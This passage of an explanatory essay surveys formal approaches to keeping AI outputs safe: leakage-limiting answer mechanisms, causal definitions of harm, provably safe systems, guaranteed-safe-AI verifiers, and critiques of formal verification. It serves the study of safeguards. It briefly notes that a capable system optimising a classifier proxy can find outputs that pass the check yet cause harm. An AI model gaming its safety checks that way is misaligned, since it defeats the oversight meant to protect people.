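Glukhov and colleagues construct one mechanism that satisfies the definition. It gives the user the model's answer with probability t, and otherwise a safe text, such as an empty one, that doesn't change anyone's beliefs. If L is the largest expected leakage of any unfiltered answer, the leakage is now:

`t · L + (1 − t) · 0 = t · L`

To keep this below ε, the provider sets t to ε / L, or to 1 if L is already small enough.

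The same calculation gives the loss to honest users. If an answer is worth U to an honest user and an empty text is worth nothing, the user can expect t · U. Suppose the two-candidate example is the worst case, so L is 0.27 bits. With a limit of 0.05 bits per answer, t is about 0.19, and honest users lose about 81% of the value. If that limit covers ten questions together, the limit per question is 0.005 bits, and the model answers about one question in 53.

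A provider could use the mechanism only for questions near a dangerous subject and answer the rest normally. But it would again have to judge questions by their meaning to decide which ones need the mechanism.

A more careful mechanism might waste fewer answers, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every mechanism. It measures usefulness by how much an honest user learns about a question of their own. In words:

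`what the honest user learns ≤ ε`
`  + what the harmful question's answer would leave open about the user's question`
`  + what the reply reveals in favour of harmless answers`

The limit has to hold for every harmful question on the list, so the one closest to the user's question matters most. For a question about cooking, the second term is large and the limit has little effect. But a doctor who treats poisoning and a poisoner may both ask what dose of a substance is dangerous. The second term is then zero, and the doctor can learn hardly more than the poisoner, apart from reassurance that something is safe. Both people need the same fact, so better filters can't remove this restriction unless the provider knows who is asking.

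### A causal definition of harm

Someone still has to decide which answers count as dangerous, and for that they need to know what harm is. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a formal definition. It uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that state how each depends on the others. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than a default level.
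2. The action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

The definition needs four inputs: the causal model, the facts of the case, a scale that gives each outcome a value, and the default. Beckers and colleagues illustrate the default with a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The researchers offer no general rule for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage, since it shows exactly where people disagree.

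In their main example, an autonomous car finds a stationary car in its path and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. On a scale from 0 to 1, being unhurt is worth 1, the injury from the fence 0.5, and a collision with the stationary car 0. If the default is 1, the car harmed Bob. According to the manufacturer, the only alternative was to do nothing, which would have been worse, so the harm was not strict. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that third option, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows which variable the two sides disagree about.

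Beckers and colleagues' rule for causation matters for answers that a recipient could have found elsewhere. They discuss a man who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the heart attack shows no difference. Their rule lets an analyst hold fixed some facts about what happened, here that the cannonball did not kill him, and the heart attack then counts as the cause.

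Suppose a model tells someone a dangerous fact that he would otherwise have looked up in a library, and he uses it to do harm. If the analyst holds fixed that he didn't use the library, the answer caused the harm. If the analyst simply compares what happened with what would have happened without the answer, the answer enabled nothing. Both verdicts are defensible, and the writer of a specification has to choose one. Under the first, a model may not repeat dangerous facts that are in every library. Under the second, it may, but the same answer becomes forbidden if the libraries remove the book.

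Researchers also disagree about how to define harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare an action with a default action instead of comparing its outcome with a default level. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm even if the patient has a rare allergic reaction, because following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that an action can cause an outcome below the default level even though nobody would call the action harmful.

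Both definitions apply to a single case in a given model. A specification for an AI's output would have to classify the output before anyone had acted on it, and for every possible recipient. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. They expect the models to have few variables, whereas a model of everyone who might read an answer would have many.

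### Provably safe systems

The case for going ahead despite all this begins with mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation. One checker that covers nearly all of mathematics is a 300-line Python program. The work is divided as in a specification interface, except that AI would also help people write the specifications.

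They would also put the checks into physical devices. Drones and machines that make DNA would not operate without a proof that the action meets an agreed specification. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Checks on the design software, the DNA machine and the drones would each stop the attack.

This proposal places the requirement on machines rather than on the answer. A text that describes a dangerous virus enables much less harm if no machine will make the virus. Tegmark and Omohundro give another example that is easy to specify, that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. If someone proves this for a real computer, it holds whatever an attacker knows, including everything an AI has told him, so the specification doesn't have to describe the attacker.

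They set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with these simpler ones.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, address outcomes directly. Their approach has three components:

- A world model predicts what would happen as a result of an AI's output.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, in terms of that model.
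- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification relative to the model.

A verifier needs a world model to check any claim about harm, because such a claim concerns what the outputs lead to. Without one, it can check only which outputs follow which inputs. The specification may include counterfactual questions and hyperproperties, so it could in principle be used to compare a recipient who has the answer with the same recipient without it.

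Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then checks every possibility. Moon and Varshney used the same method for an AI whose behaviour nobody could predict. It works well for a machine that must stay safe whatever people around it do, but less well for advice, because some recipients would do harm even if they received no answer. A specification that forbids all harm would then fail for every answer.

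The guarantee is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a proof that covers n steps, with a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step:

`probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ`

If the error is at most 0.1% per step, a proof for 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety in the real world. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

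A specification that rules out harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice harms someone can depend on many facts. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A designer could use a measurable substitute, such as the judgement of a trained classifier, but a capable system that optimises for the substitute tends to find outputs that satisfy it and still cause harm.

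### Where harm has a physical measure

Specifications are much easier to write when people already agree on how to measure harm. Engineers routinely prove, relative to a model, that a robot will not collide with anything or that a controller will keep a machine within a safe range. "The distance to the nearest obstacle is never zero" is an ordinary assertion about one trace. The table compares some of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, from easier to harder.

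| Specification | What harm means | What someone has to model or list |
|---|---|---|
| nobody logs in without valid credentials | unauthorised access | the computer and its software |
| a robot never collides with anything | contact | the robot and its surroundings |
| a DNA machine never makes certain pathogens | a match with the list | the pathogens |
| medical research software proposes no molecule above a set potency | effect on the body | how a molecule's structure determines its effect |
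| a chatbot never gives harmful advice | no agreed measure | everyone who might act on the advice |

The history of engineering is somewhat encouraging. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while failure rates are now below 0.4% per decade. They credit a better theoretical understanding of structures. A society can also require quantitative evidence of safety before it has perfect theories. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares this with the rules for selling medicines.

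### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbol systems, not to the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool ruled out program failures from certain internal faults, but it did not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software.

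Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need a starting state, and Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

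A chatbot's answers may be even harder to specify as harmless, because its developers can't know whether a reader will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so they don't know whose mind they would have to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon. He accepts that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but sees little evidence that it can supply the missing models and data. He adds that a customer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine that is running, especially if the machine is a chatbot on a distant server. A chip buyer has the same problem when a factory changes the transistors after an engineer has checked the gates.

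A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed only narrower checks than the essay attacks, such as machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires a list and a comparison. The objection is only partly fair. Their paper does give that example, but Dickson also quotes it as proposing proofs that, for any specific sequence, the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Such a proof would need a model of what the sequence can do, and so would Tegmark and Omohundro's demand that design software produce only designs "provably safe for humans", so Dickson's criticism applies to both. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody yet knows what much of our own genetic material does.

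Under the narrower proposal, a machine that checks a list will still make a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, just as OpenTitan's checks missed any asset that the engineers forgot. The check is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show that everything the machine makes is harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a reasonable argument against anyone who says that the world can't be predicted at all. But a verifier has to rule out every harmful course of action before the first step, while a planner needs only one course of action that works and can correct its mistakes along the way.

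Defenders of formal verification also point out that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. This helps most when the claim concerns the system itself. Proving that a server resists attack requires a model of that server, but proving that a program will never help anyone attack some other server would require a model of every server the program could reach, including faults nobody has discovered yet.
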